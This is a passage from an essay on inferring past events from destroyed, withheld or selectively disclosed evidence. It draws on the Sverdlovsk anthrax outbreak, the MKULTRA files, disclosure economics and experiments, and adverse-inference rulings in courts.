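It can be hard to tell which kind of evidence a witness is offering. If a clerk also smelled the chemical that morning, the ceiling does not apply to that part of the testimony, because it doesn't come from the log. An angler who heard about the log in the pub and then "remembered" seeing small fish die first is, like a clerk, partly reporting what the log said.

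### Optimists and pessimists about the past

Losing one record matters less when there are many other ways to establish what happened. The philosopher David Lewis, who named the asymmetry of overdetermination, thought that an event nearly always leaves many separate groups of traces, each of which would be enough to establish it.

Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, illustrates this with the difficulty of committing a perfect crime. The criminal would have to get rid of footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin, disturbed dust and even the light travelling out into space. Each needs a separate act, since wiping away the fingerprints leaves the footprints. Preventing the crime takes only one act, such as not firing the gun. Faking a past event is also hard, because the forger will usually leave other traces that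 reveal the forgery.

Cleland applies the point to the extinction of the dinosaurs. She argues that scientists would still have had excellent grounds for believing in the impact if the clay had contained no extra iridium. The same layer also holds microscopic droplets of glass, and soot and ash at tens of thousands of times their normal levels.

Lewis's claim helps investigators less than it seems to, because it requires only that the traces exist. They may be too small, too scattered or too complicated for anyone to decode. Light from last year's fire, for example, is still travelling through space, but no investigator will ever catch up with it. Cleland also accepts that groups of traces may only make an event probable, and that traces fade and may eventually disappear.

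The philosopher Derek Turner is more pessimistic. He argued in 2007 that what scientists know about fossilisation gives them positive reasons to think that some facts are lost for good, because the process that made the fossil also removed the evidence. One of his examples was the colour of dinosaurs, but three years later two research teams inferred the colours of feathered dinosaurs from microscopic pigment structures in their fossils. His argument still holds wherever no such structures survived. In *Historical geology*, Turner (2013) agrees that Cleland's description of method fits a good deal of geological practice, but thinks that some important research involves no search for a smoking gun.

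Sober and Steel use a theorem about systems that change at random to work out how quickly information about the past is lost. In these systems, the chances of each change stay fixed and depend only on the present state. If every state can be reached from every other and the system does not move in a fixed cycle, the information that the present carries about the past falls exponentially towards zero.

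A rumour about the log becomes less reliable with each retelling. Suppose the clerk tells a colleague, who tells another, and each person has a 95% chance of passing on the last version correctly. Each link is as reliable as the log itself, but after ten links, counting the log as the first, the story matches the true cause only 67% of the time and has a ratio of 2.1. After twenty links, the figures are 56% and 1.3.

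Some information may last forever, though, if a system can get stuck in a state. In Sober and Steel's model of an evolving population, one of two traits eventually takes over, and without mutation the population then never changes again. However long ago the population started, its final state is still evidence that the winning trait was common at the start rather than rare.

The data-processing inequality applies only within a single chain. A hundred living descendants may together provide more information about their remote common ancestor than about a more recent ancestor shared by only two of them. Similarly, an old event that left many separate traces can be easier to establish than a recent one that left few.

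The two sides disagree less than it appears. Lewis and Cleland emphasise how many routes lead from an event to the present, while Turner, like Sober and Steel, emphasises what is lost along each. An investigator has to consider both. It would take thirteen separate rumours that the factory was to blame, each twenty links long, to exceed the log's ratio of 19. If too few routes survive, no amount of work will settle the question.

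### What a deliberate destroyer changes

These arguments mostly concern accidental losses, whereas a manager chooses which pages to shred.

Suppose five independent traces all point to the factory: the log, with a ratio of 19, the angler's report, with a ratio of 4, and three minor ones with a ratio of 2 each. Together they multiply to 608. If accident removes two of the five at random, there is a 60% chance that the log survives, and the remaining three then multiply to at least 76. If the manager removes two, he takes the log and a minor trace that the factory also holds, perhaps a meter reading from a pump. The rest multiply to 16, which gives F a probability of 94% and leaves the investigator just short of a 95% standard. (This leaves aside whatever the shredding itself reveals.)

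An institution can lose the same number of documents by accident or because someone there chose which ones to lose. A report that it "lost only a few files" is therefore not reassuring if the files were chosen.

Destruction also makes different pasts look the same. As Sober and Steel point out, if two past states lead to the same present state, an investigator cannot tell them apart even with perfect knowledge of the present. A missing page leaves the same gap whether or not it recorded a discharge. The surviving files also need some caution, because a factory that has been through its own files had a reason to keep the harmless ones.

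But the manager can destroy only what he can reach, knows about and recognises as dangerous. If he shreds every copy of the log, the angler's evidence still survives. This limit matters most when the event had effects outside the institution, as it did in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979.

### Sverdlovsk: the KGB takes the medical records

Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals, and people occasionally catch it from them. In April and May 1979 it killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, while US agencies blamed an accidental release into the air from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

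In 1988 Soviet physicians visited the United States and presented the official account. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and said animals south of the city had been falling ill since late March. Several American scientists who heard them, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence. Almost everything the scientists then knew about the patients had come from an interested party.

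Meselson's team visited Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes what the team used instead.

| Substitute source | What it contained |
|---|---|
| A government list for compensating families | Names, birth years and addresses of 68 people who died |
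| Household interviews | The whereabouts of 43 of the dead and 9 survivors before they fell ill |
| Grave markers | 61 names that were also on the list, and 5 markers with illegible or missing plates |
| Pathologists' notes | 42 autopsies with a diagnosis of anthrax |
| Hospital lists | About 110 people whom doctors had apparently screened, 48 of them marked as dead |
| Full case histories | 5 survivors |

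The team could check the compensation list, which officials had compiled from KGB records, against the autopsy notes and hospital lists. It included 41 of the 42 people in the autopsy notes and 46 of the 48 whom the hospital lists marked as dead. A list that left out half the victims would be unlikely to include so many of these people, unless the other sources had missed the same victims. The team concluded that the compensation list might include most or all of the dead.

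They then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Sixty fell within a narrow zone about 4 kilometres long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Bad meat could hardly have produced this pattern, since people who worked in the zone bought and ate their food all over the city.

The most useful cases at first looked like exceptions. Nine patients lived and worked outside the affected part of the city, but interviews showed that five of them had attended military reserve classes that week at an army base next to Compound 19. Relatives said the classes began on Monday 2 April, and one family's diary notes confirmed this. The reservists went home every evening, so they must have been exposed to the spores during the day, on or after that Monday.

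The weather records narrowed this to a single day, 2 April. It was the only day between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness on 4 April when the wind blew along the line of the zone. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the reports had wind from that direction. The readings came from the city's airport, but the team obtained them from an archive in Boulder, Colorado, beyond the KGB's reach.

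Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the facility. The official account had said that the bad meat came from these animals. Some of the documents about them came from P. N. Burgasov, who was deputy health minister at the time and a co-author of that account. He presumably thought the documents supported it. An official deciding what evidence to keep can misjudge what it will show once it is mapped.

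One document among the animal records fits the conclusion of Meselson and colleagues less well, because it mentions the forced slaughter of a sheep on 28 March, five days before the supposed release. If that sheep had anthrax, the disease was already present in the area, as the official account said. But the earliest deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April, and one earlier case would not explain why the human victims had been in a line downwind of the facility.

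Two of the pathologists who performed the autopsies, Abramova and Grinberg, kept notes and preserved tissue hidden from the KGB. This evidence, which did not depend on maps, showed that the victims had breathed in the spores, as Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*. The official account was that most of them had eaten contaminated meat.

Researchers kept learning from this tissue for decades. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues, 2008) placed the bacterium in one of the 12 known genetic subgroups. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reported its genome and compared it with those of other strains. On its own, the genome does little to distinguish a leak from contaminated meat, because a military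 laboratory's strain would originally have come from nature too. But investigators could compare it with the facility's own stock if they ever obtained a sample.

The evidence confirms that the source was Compound 19, but Meselson and colleagues could not say what the facility had been doing or why the spores escaped. Their estimates of how much was released differed by a factor of about 150. Most of the evidence that might have answered these questions was inside the compound, where the team conducted no interviews.

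The number of victims is also disputed. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) cites counts of 66 deaths from Soviet reports and about 105 from witnesses, as well as an article that put the toll as high as a thousand. It attributes the uncertainty to the KGB, which reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The highest figure is hard to reconcile with the overlaps between the lists of victims, though comparing the lists would not reveal deaths that the military had kept out of civilian hospitals. At least some of the confiscated information survived, since the government later used KGB records to compile its list.

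### MKULTRA: the accounts survive

The evidence lost from MKULTRA was harder to replace. MKULTRA was a CIA programme that funded research on drugs and behaviour control from 1953 to 1964. Some experimenters gave people LSD without telling them. In January 1973 the agency's director, Richard Helms, had the files destroyed. When Senate committees investigated in 1975, they had to rely mainly on a 1963 report by the CIA's inspector general.

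In 1977 a CIA employee answering freedom of information requests searched a records centre outside Washington and found seven boxes of MKULTRA papers. *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the record of a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing that August, explains how they survived. The branch that ran the programme normally kept the financial papers for sensitive projects in its project files, but for some reason its budget section had sent these to storage in 1970 among its own retired papers. The staff who destroyed the files in 1973 missed them, as did the staff who searched for evidence in 1975.

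The CIA's new director, Stansfield Turner, told the senators that nobody had tried to conceal the boxes during the earlier searches. He had an interest in saying so, and the agency had waited from March until July to tell Congress about the discovery. But the boxes had also escaped the shredding in 1973, which would be odd if the people who wanted the files gone had known where to find them, so the misfiling was probably a mistake.

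The folders covered 149 subprojects and named 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions. They probably covered nearly all the subprojects, because the inspector general had counted 144 in 1963, a year before the programme ended. They were also good evidence about funding. Investigators already knew that the CIA had contributed $375,000 to the building fund of a private medical institution. The new papers showed that the agency had paid through an intermediary, so that the gift looked like a private donation and attracted matching federal funds.

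The papers were much worse evidence about what the researchers had done. Six subprojects definitely involved tests on people who did not know about them. Another 19 probably used volunteers but may have included unwitting subjects, so between 6 and 25 drug subprojects had unwitting subjects. The CIA could not determine the purpose of three subprojects. None of the papers named anyone who had unknowingly received drugs, and the director could say only that his staff were looking for clues to their identities.

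A payment voucher kept separately from the project files can show just as much after those files are destroyed. But it can show only a little, because many different experiments could have produced the same voucher. At Sverdlovsk, the victims' families knew who had died and where they had worked, but the people the CIA drugged often did not know they had been part of an experiment, so they could not come forward as witnesses to it.

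Senator Edward Kennedy complained that his investigators could not find anyone from the agency who remembered the details, not even the director who had ordered the destruction or the official who had run the programme.

Some of the evidence the senators wanted had never existed. According to the inspector general's report, the practice in 1963 was "to maintain no records of the planning and approval of test programs". An estimate that assumes the files were once complete will therefore overstate how much evidence was lost through their destruction, though not necessarily how much was lost through the agency's secrecy.

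It also took a long time to learn what had survived. In September 1977, the director was still reporting on the search for documents (CIA, *Statement of Director of Central Intelligence*, 1977). In June 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that the agency was declassifying newly discovered MKULTRA documents (Cathell, *CIA declassifying newly discovered MKUltra documents*, 2026). *CIA MKULTRA Hearing* (2026) reports that they include files on a subproject about forgery. Investigators in 1975 could not tell which records the CIA had destroyed and which it still held.

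## What hiding evidence reveals about what was hidden

Shredding the log page destroyed evidence, but the fact that somebody shredded it is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio compares how probable the shredding would be if the factory were guilty with how probable it would be if the factory were innocent. People who say that only the guilty hide things assume that innocent factories almost never do, while people who say that hiding proves nothing assume that guilty and innocent factories do it equally often. Both assumptions are about how a particular party behaves, and an investigator can check them to some extent.

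### Two factories that shred

Suppose the factory's managers would shred the page 60% of the time if the factory was to blame (F) and 30% of the time if the cause was natural (N), because innocent managers also panic. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.6/0.3 = 2, so shredding raises the probability of F from 50% to 67%. Now suppose the managers of a different factory hide almost everything, and would shred the page 95% of the time under F and 90% under N. The ratio is 1.06, so shredding raises the probability of F by about one point.

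| | Factory that hides mostly when guilty | Factory that hides almost everything |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of suppression if F is true | 60% | 95% |
| Probability of suppression if N is true | 30% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of suppression | 2 | 1.06 |
| Probability of F after suppression | 67% | 51% |
| Probability of F if the factory offers the page, before anyone reads it | 36% | 33% |

The bottom row follows from the risk principle. If hiding the page counts against a factory, offering it must count in the factory's favour. For the secretive factory, an offer is much stronger evidence than a refusal, because that factory so rarely offers.

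Often the investigator knows that the page is missing but not why. Suppose one in ten of the pages that nobody shreds disappears by accident. For the less secretive factory, the page is then missing 64% of the time under F and 37% of the time under N, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.7. If half of the unshredded pages disappear by accident, the ratio falls to 1.2. Proof that someone destroyed the page is therefore useful even if nobody can recover what was on it.

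If the manager knew nothing about the cause except what was on the page, his decision to shred it is a consequence of the page, like the clerk's memory. The shredding then cannot be stronger evidence than the page itself, whose ratio was at most 19. If a copy turns up, the investigator should use the copy and drop the ratio of 2, even if the copy clears the factory. The shredding would still count as evidence only if the manager had other knowledge of the cause, for example because he had seen an open valve.

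The investigator also should not multiply the ratio by itself for every missing file. A manager who deletes the log, the pump readings and the emails in one afternoon has probably made one decision. If so, the deletions together have a ratio of about 2, not 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

### Three conditions for the inference

Suppressing evidence is a good sign of guilt only if whoever suppressed it knows the truth, an innocent party would have gained by disclosing it, and secrecy is not routine.

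If a manager does not know what killed the fish, his shredding a page cannot reveal the cause. If he orders his staff to destroy every file unread as soon as he hears of the deaths, he will do so equally often under F and N, so the ratio is 1 however bad it looks. If he has partial knowledge, shredding is weaker evidence than it would be if he knew the cause. For example, he might guess the cause correctly 70% of the time, and shred the page 60% of the time when he thinks the factory killed the fish and 30% of the time when he thinks it did not. He would then shred it 51% of the time under F and 39% of the time under N, a ratio of 1.3.

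The missed test at the dairy on the Blackwater probably doesn't help show what killed the fish, because the dairy missed it six days before anglers raised the alarm. If staff knew of no spill at the time, they were as likely to skip the test whatever killed the fish.

A party can also avoid collecting evidence in the first place. A factory that never measures its discharge, for example, has no measurements to destroy or withhold. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, cite a 1985 paper by Matthews and Postlewaite, which argues that sellers may avoid collecting data on the quality of their own products so that nobody can later demand the results.

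An innocent factory usually gains by showing a clean log, but the page that clears it of killing the fish might also record an unrelated breach or reveal how it makes its product. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) defines information as proprietary if disclosing it could change the firm's future earnings, and innocent firms have good reason to hide such information. They may also keep quiet when they cannot tell how an audience will take the news, a situation discussed in *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Governments can have such motives too, as Iraq's did when it concealed evidence about weapons it no longer had.

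Routine secrecy weakens the inference that hidden evidence was unfavorable, even when the party hiding it knows what it shows. Ostrovsky and Schwarz, in *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets*, give the example of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose official transcripts for employers and graduate schools omit information that the institute has. If it does this for every student, an employer can infer nothing about one applicant from the omission. Some parties make secrecy routine for this reason. Jin and colleagues describe a model by Michael Grubb in which a firm withholds even good news, because disclosing it would make later silence harder to explain when the news is bad.

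In the opposite case, a factory has published its log every week for ten years and withholds a single week. An investigator can estimate how routine a firm's secrecy is from earlier incidents whose cause is now known. If the firm also withheld its logs after nine out of ten incidents for which it turned out not to be responsible, that gives some support to a figure like 90% for the chance that it would withhold them when it is not responsible.

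The KGB's confiscation of the medical records at Sverdlovsk meets two of the conditions fairly well. If people had died from eating bad meat, the records would have shown mostly intestinal anthrax, and the Soviet government would have had good reason to publish them. Officials who could read the autopsy reports could also have known that the victims had inhaled the spores. But the Soviet state kept a great deal secret whether or not it had anything to hide. If an analyst put the probability of confiscation at 95% after a leak and 70% after an outbreak from meat, to use invented figures, the confiscation would raise the odds of a leak over meat by a factor of only about 1.4. The preserved tissue and the map of the victims were far better evidence of a leak.

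### Why silence unravels

The percentages for the two factories were assumptions about their habits. Economists have tried to derive such figures from what each party has to gain. They start from the argument that silence should be as damaging as the worst possible evidence.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a box of apples to show what buyers can infer from a seller's silence. The box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and the buyers know that he knows. He may keep quiet or be vague, but he cannot lie. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this, so he states the true number.

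Grossman chose a seller with a strong motive to mislead, a monopolist who sells to each customer only once. He concluded that even this seller could not mislead rational buyers. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year.

Suppose a factory's log for the week can show any of five equally likely levels, from 1, a heavy discharge, to 5, perfectly clean water. Every factory wants the investigator to think its level is as high as possible. If all factories withhold their logs, the investigator's best estimate for each is the average, 3.

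| Levels still silent | Investigator's estimate for a silent factory | Who would now do better by showing the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Factories at levels 4 and 5 lose if the investigator assumes they are average, so they show their logs. The investigator then knows that a silent factory is at level 3 or below and lowers the estimate to 2, which gives factories at level 3 a reason to show theirs. Economists call this process unravelling. It doesn't have to happen in actual rounds, because a factory that can work through the table will disclose at once. Only the worst factories stay silent, so everyone can tell that a silent factory is one of the worst.

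Withholding a factory's log is as incriminating as a page that records the discharge only if an innocent factory with a clean log would always show it. That requires several assumptions, all of which must hold. The factory must have the log and know what is in it, and the investigator must know this. The factory must lose nothing by showing the log and be unable to forge it. The investigator must also draw the right conclusion from the factory's silence.

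### When there may be nothing to show

In an origin investigation, the assumption most likely to fail is that the evidence exists. Dye offered two theories of why managers withhold nonproprietary information, and later work took up the one in which investors may not know whether the managers have any information. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the managers have no information or have bad news, so some managers with bad news can stay silent without revealing it.

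In the river case, suppose the factory kept a log that week with probability *p*, and that the log, if it exists, is always right. A guilty factory is silent whether or not it has a log. An innocent one shows its clean log if it has one, so it is silent only with probability 1 − *p*. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore

> 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

Starting from even odds, the probability of F after silence is 1 ÷ (2 − *p*).

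| Probability that a log exists | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability that the factory is to blame | Probability that it is hiding an incriminating log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 59% | 18% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 77% | 54% |
| 95% | 20 | 95% | 90% |

The two right-hand columns show the probability that a silent factory is guilty and the probability that it has an incriminating log. When a log exists 70% of the time, the factory is probably guilty, but the chance that it has an incriminating log is only slightly above 50%. The difference is the chance that the factory is guilty but never kept a log. Accusing the factory of hiding a log is therefore a stronger claim than saying it probably caused the deaths, and the accusation could be wrong even if the factory did cause them.

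With five levels, the same doubt stops the unravelling partway. If 70% of factories have a log, those at levels 3, 4 and 5 disclose it, while those at levels 1 and 2 stay silent, as do the factories without one. The average level of the silent factories is about 2.3, so a factory at level 2 would harm itself by disclosing. If 30% have a log, the average is about 2.8. Factories at level 2 disclose only when more than five in six factories have a log.

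Jung and Kwon point out that a later disclosure can reveal that a party was withholding evidence earlier. Suppose a factory at level 2 has said nothing, and then an angler's water sample makes the investigator suspect level 1. The factory now gains by producing its log to show that the discharge was less severe than suspected, but doing so also proves that it had the log all along.

The more evidence people expect a party to have, the worse its silence looks. This is obvious when there is only one log, and *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) proves a general version for parties that may hold many kinds of evidence in different combinations. In Rappoport's definition, one observer expects more evidence than another if that observer gives relatively more weight to cases in which the party could withhold something and pass for a less well-informed one.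 For example, a prosecutor with DNA evidence can pass for one without it, but a prosecutor with no DNA evidence cannot prove that there is none. Rappoport shows that a party does worse in front of the observer who expects more, whatever evidence it really has. As a real example, he cites Shelton, Kim and Barak's 2009 finding that jurors who knew more about forensic science were less likely to convict on the same evidence.

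An interested party therefore always prefers to look as if it had few records. The CIA gained this advantage by keeping no records of how it planned and approved the MKULTRA tests, whatever its reason for doing so. By contrast, a rule that requires a factory to keep a log raises *p*, which makes a missing log more incriminating even if the rule does not require anyone to hand the log over.

### How people read silence in experiments

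Disclosure theory assumes that the audience is suitably suspicious. Jin and colleagues tested this on 324 people, most of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard. (The figures here come from the 2018 revision of their working paper; the journal article, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), reached the same conclusion.)

The participants played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round a computer gave one person, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, to the nearest half. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, while senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed. Under full unravelling, senders would report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would always take silence to mean 1.

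Senders reported about 95% of the fives, more than 80% of the threes, 44.5% of the twos and 11% of the ones. Receivers recognized that an unreported number was likely to be low, but they underestimated how low.

| Version of the game | Average hidden number | Average guess after silence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, same role throughout | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| No feedback, roles assigned afresh each round | 1.80 | 2.28 |
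| Feedback after each round, roles assigned afresh | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Without feedback, senders gained by hiding a two, because the average receiver guessed that the hidden number was higher. Senders seem to have understood this, since their beliefs about the guesses were accurate on average. Receivers were worse at judging senders, even though many of them had played both roles. Paying receivers ten times as much did not significantly reduce their losses, and neither did showing them how often senders had reported each number.

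Seeing the true number after every round helped receivers guess more accurately. Over the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 on average when the hidden number averaged 1.46. Those without feedback who always played the same role guessed 2.18 on average when it averaged 1.59. Origin investigators are closer to the group without feedback, because they may never find out that they misread a firm's silence.

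A receiver who followed the theory and guessed 1 whenever the sender stayed silent would have guessed about 0.7 too low in the games without feedback. That is a bigger error than the average receiver's, which was 0.5 too high. Real senders sometimes stay silent even when their information is not the worst possible, so an investigator who treats every refusal as a confession will also go wrong.

*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) repeated the basic game and compared it with one in which the sender had two numbers and could reveal either, both or neither. The researchers expected receivers to become more suspicious when a sender showed one number and hid the other. Senders expected this too, and reported ones and twos 33.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% in the basic game. But in both games, receivers' guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3, the average for all numbers, as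 if the sender had not chosen what to hide.

Other recent results are less consistent. Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, made buyers uncertain how much evidence a seller had to choose from. The buyers adjusted well and, if anything, became more sceptical. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that competing sellers disclosed more but that buyers trusted them too much, which cancelled the benefit. Describing the situation as competitive was enough to change how the buyers behaved. An investigator might likewise place too much trust in two rival suspects who each release documents that harm the other. These experiments suggest that people can draw sensible conclusions from silence in some settings, but not reliably.

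### True evidence chosen by an interested party

An interested party can mislead an investigation without staying silent or lying, by releasing some genuine documents and withholding the rest. An investigator who checks only whether each document is authentic will miss this, because what a document proves also depends on how the party chose it.

The Monty Hall problem illustrates this. A car is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the others. The player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers the player the chance to switch to door 2. Many people think switching makes no difference, because two doors remain closed and the goat is equally compatible with the car being behind either.

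In the usual version of the Monty Hall problem, the host must open a door that the player did not pick and that has a goat behind it. Suppose the player picks door 1. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If the car is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and he opens door 3 half the time. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so switching wins two times out of three. If the host follows different rules, seeing a goat behind door 3 can lead to different odds.

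| How the host chooses | Probability of seeing the goat behind door 3 if the car is behind door 1 | The same if the car is behind door 2 | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| He must show a goat, and picks at random if he has a choice | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| He opens door 2 or 3 at random and might have revealed the car | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| He opens door 3 whenever there is a goat behind it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
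| He opens a door only when the player has already picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The host in the bottom row wants the player to lose, and a player who applies the textbook answer will lose every time. A factory manager who knows which of his three outlets leaked is in a similar position if he hands over a genuine record that clears outlet 3. Whether the investigator should then be more suspicious of outlet 1 or outlet 2 depends on why the manager chose that record.

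Economists call it naive to take released evidence at face value. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines a naive belief as what a person would believe if the sender had disclosed the outcome of every test. How far this belief is from the truth depends on how much evidence the sender had to choose from. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues varied that amount in an experiment with 414 students, reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026).

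The sender in the game knew whether an urn was red or yellow and wanted the receiver to think it was red. Each ball carried a letter. As made up 45% of the balls in the red urn but only 10% in the yellow urn, so an A drawn at random has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of red. A computer drew a number of balls from the urn, and the sender could show the receiver one of them, or up to three in some versions. The sender could not change the letters, and the receiver knew how many balls the computer had drawn.

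A sender who always shows the best balls makes the As much less informative. With 50 balls to choose from, the chance of having at least one A is over 99% even if the urn is yellow. These are the probabilities of a red urn that a receiver should infer from such a sender:

| What the receiver sees | No choice: the sender shows every ball drawn | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A | 82% | 60% | 50% |
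| Three As | 99% | 93% | 53% |

Three A balls are strong evidence if the sender chose them from ten balls but almost no evidence if the sender chose them from fifty, even though the three balls are the same in both cases.

In the experiment, receivers who saw a single A put the probability of red at 82% on average when the computer had drawn one ball, which is exactly right. When it had drawn 50, they said 64%, which allowed for the selection, but not enough. Some senders were more scrupulous than the table assumes. In the versions with three balls to show, between 9% and 17% held back their best balls when the urn was yellow, apparently to avoid misleading anyone. But even given how senders actually behaved, receivers in the game with one ball out of 50 guessed about ten points too high.

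Farina and colleagues also compared selection with silence. Receivers made errors of similar size in response to each, but selection did more damage overall because senders used it far more. When the computer drew only as many balls as the sender could show, senders withheld about a third of them. When it drew 10 or 50, they almost always showed as many as the rules allowed, so requiring them to do so would have changed very little. Similarly, an investigator who receives all three readings a factory promised may be seeing a selection from a larger set.

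The receivers in this experiment knew how many balls there were, whereas investigators usually don't know how much evidence there was to begin with. A factory that releases three clean readings seldom mentions how many it took. The investigator should find this out before deciding what the readings prove, perhaps from the meter's settings or the laboratory's invoices. If the total is unknown, the readings' value as evidence could fall anywhere between the left-hand and right-hand columns of the table.

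Demanding more readings also helps, because the factory will eventually run out of good ones. It is better still for the investigator to pick readings at random, say three of the 50 the meter made, because the factory then can't influence which ones are chosen. This works only if all 50 still exist. If a manager deleted the worst 40 the night before, a random draw can only include the ten best.

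## Why courts presume against a party that destroys evidence

Spoliation is the legal term for destroying or altering evidence, as when a factory deletes its readings before an investigator can see them. English and American courts have long let jurors assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to whoever destroyed it, which is called an adverse inference. This resembles the reasoning an origin investigator needs, but courts also use it to compensate the other side and to deter people from destroying evidence, and neither aim has any bearing on what happened.

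### The goldsmith and the missing jewel

The best-known early example is *Armory v Delamirie*, which the Court of King's Bench decided in 1722. A chimney sweeper's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh it, and the goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence. When the boy refused and asked for the jewel back, the apprentice gave him the empty socket.

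When the boy sued, the jury could not see the jewel, so several jewellers testified how much the finest one that fitted the socket would be worth. The chief justice told the jurors that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was of lower quality, they should "presume the strongest against him" and award the value of the best, which they did.

The jury used this presumption only to value the jewel, not to decide whether the shop had taken anything. The size of the socket limited that value, and the goldsmith could have avoided the presumption by producing the jewel in court.

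The goldsmith's failure to produce the jewel suggests that it was one of the finest only if he still had it. In that case, the argument about the seller's box of apples applies: he would have saved money by producing anything less than the best. If he had already sold it, he could not produce it whatever its quality, so the best estimate is the average value. Suppose jewels of that size came in five equally common grades, worth £2, £4, £6, £8 and £10. The best estimate for a sold jewel would be £6. But if juries always awarded £6, a goldsmith could take a £10 jewel, pay £6 and keep the difference. If they award £10, he can never profit, so the award is a sensible deterrent even when the jewel was worth less.

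### Three purposes in one instruction

In *Nation-Wide Check Corp. v. Forest Hills Distributors* (1982), a US federal appeals court gave two reasons for the adverse inference. One was the "common sense observation" that someone who knowingly destroys a relevant document is more likely to have felt threatened by it than someone who keeps it. The other was that the inference punishes and deters destruction. In *Kronisch v. United States* (1998), another appeals court described a third reason, which was to restore the harmed side to the position it would have been in if the evidence had survived. Scheindlin and Orr (2014) quote both rulings in *The Adverse Inference Instruction After Revised Rule 37(e)* and complain that judges and scholars often confuse these purposes. Shira Scheindlin was a federal judge who had written several influential opinions on lost electronic evidence.

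Only the common-sense observation concerns what happened. It is a claim about the likelihood ratio of suppression. That ratio was 2 for the factory that hides evidence mostly when guilty, so the shredded page raised the probability that the factory was to blame (F) from 50% to 67%. If a judge told jurors to treat the page as if it had recorded a large discharge, they would use the likelihood ratio for such a page, which was 19, and arrive at 95%. The extra 28 percentage points may be fair compensation or a fair punishment, but they aren't based on any evidence about what happened to the fish.

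Compensating a party for destroyed evidence is different from treating the destruction as evidence, but the two are easy to confuse because the party really has lost something. Suppose an angling club sues the factory and has to show that F is more probable than not. The other evidence puts F at 50%, so the club loses without the page. The page had a 50% chance of raising the probability of F to 95%, which would have won the case, and a 50% chance of lowering it to 5%. Shredding the page took away the club's 50% chance of winning. But the average of 95% and 5% is still 50%, so the club's loss is no reason to change the probability of F.

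Deterrence has even less to do with what happened to the fish in this river, because a judge who wants to discourage shredding documents has to consider how much people gain from it and how often they get caught.

Judges can word the instruction more or less harshly. According to Scheindlin and Orr, the harshest version requires jurors to accept certain facts as true. A milder one requires them to presume something unless the party that lost the evidence rebuts it, and the mildest merely permits them to draw the inference. In *Mali v. Federal Insurance Co.*, the owners of a barn that had burned down told their insurer that they had no photographs of its upper floor, but one of their own witnesses recalled seeing one. The judge allowed jurors to infer that the photograph would have harmed the owners' case, but only if they first found three things:

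- the photograph existed or had existed;
- only the owners had it;
- they had not satisfactorily explained why they didn't produce it.

In 2013 the appeals court ruled that this instruction was not a punishment, because it only explained an inference jurors were already free to draw. An investigator should ask the same questions about a factory's missing log, starting with whether the log ever existed.

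### Intent and carelessness

US appeals courts used to disagree about how much blame an adverse inference required. About half demanded bad faith, while some accepted ordinary negligence. A 2015 amendment to the rules for federal civil cases settled the matter for electronic records, though not for paper or physical objects. The amended text and the drafting committee's reasons appear together in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*. A judge now has to ask:

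1. Should the party have preserved the record because it was in a lawsuit or could foresee one?
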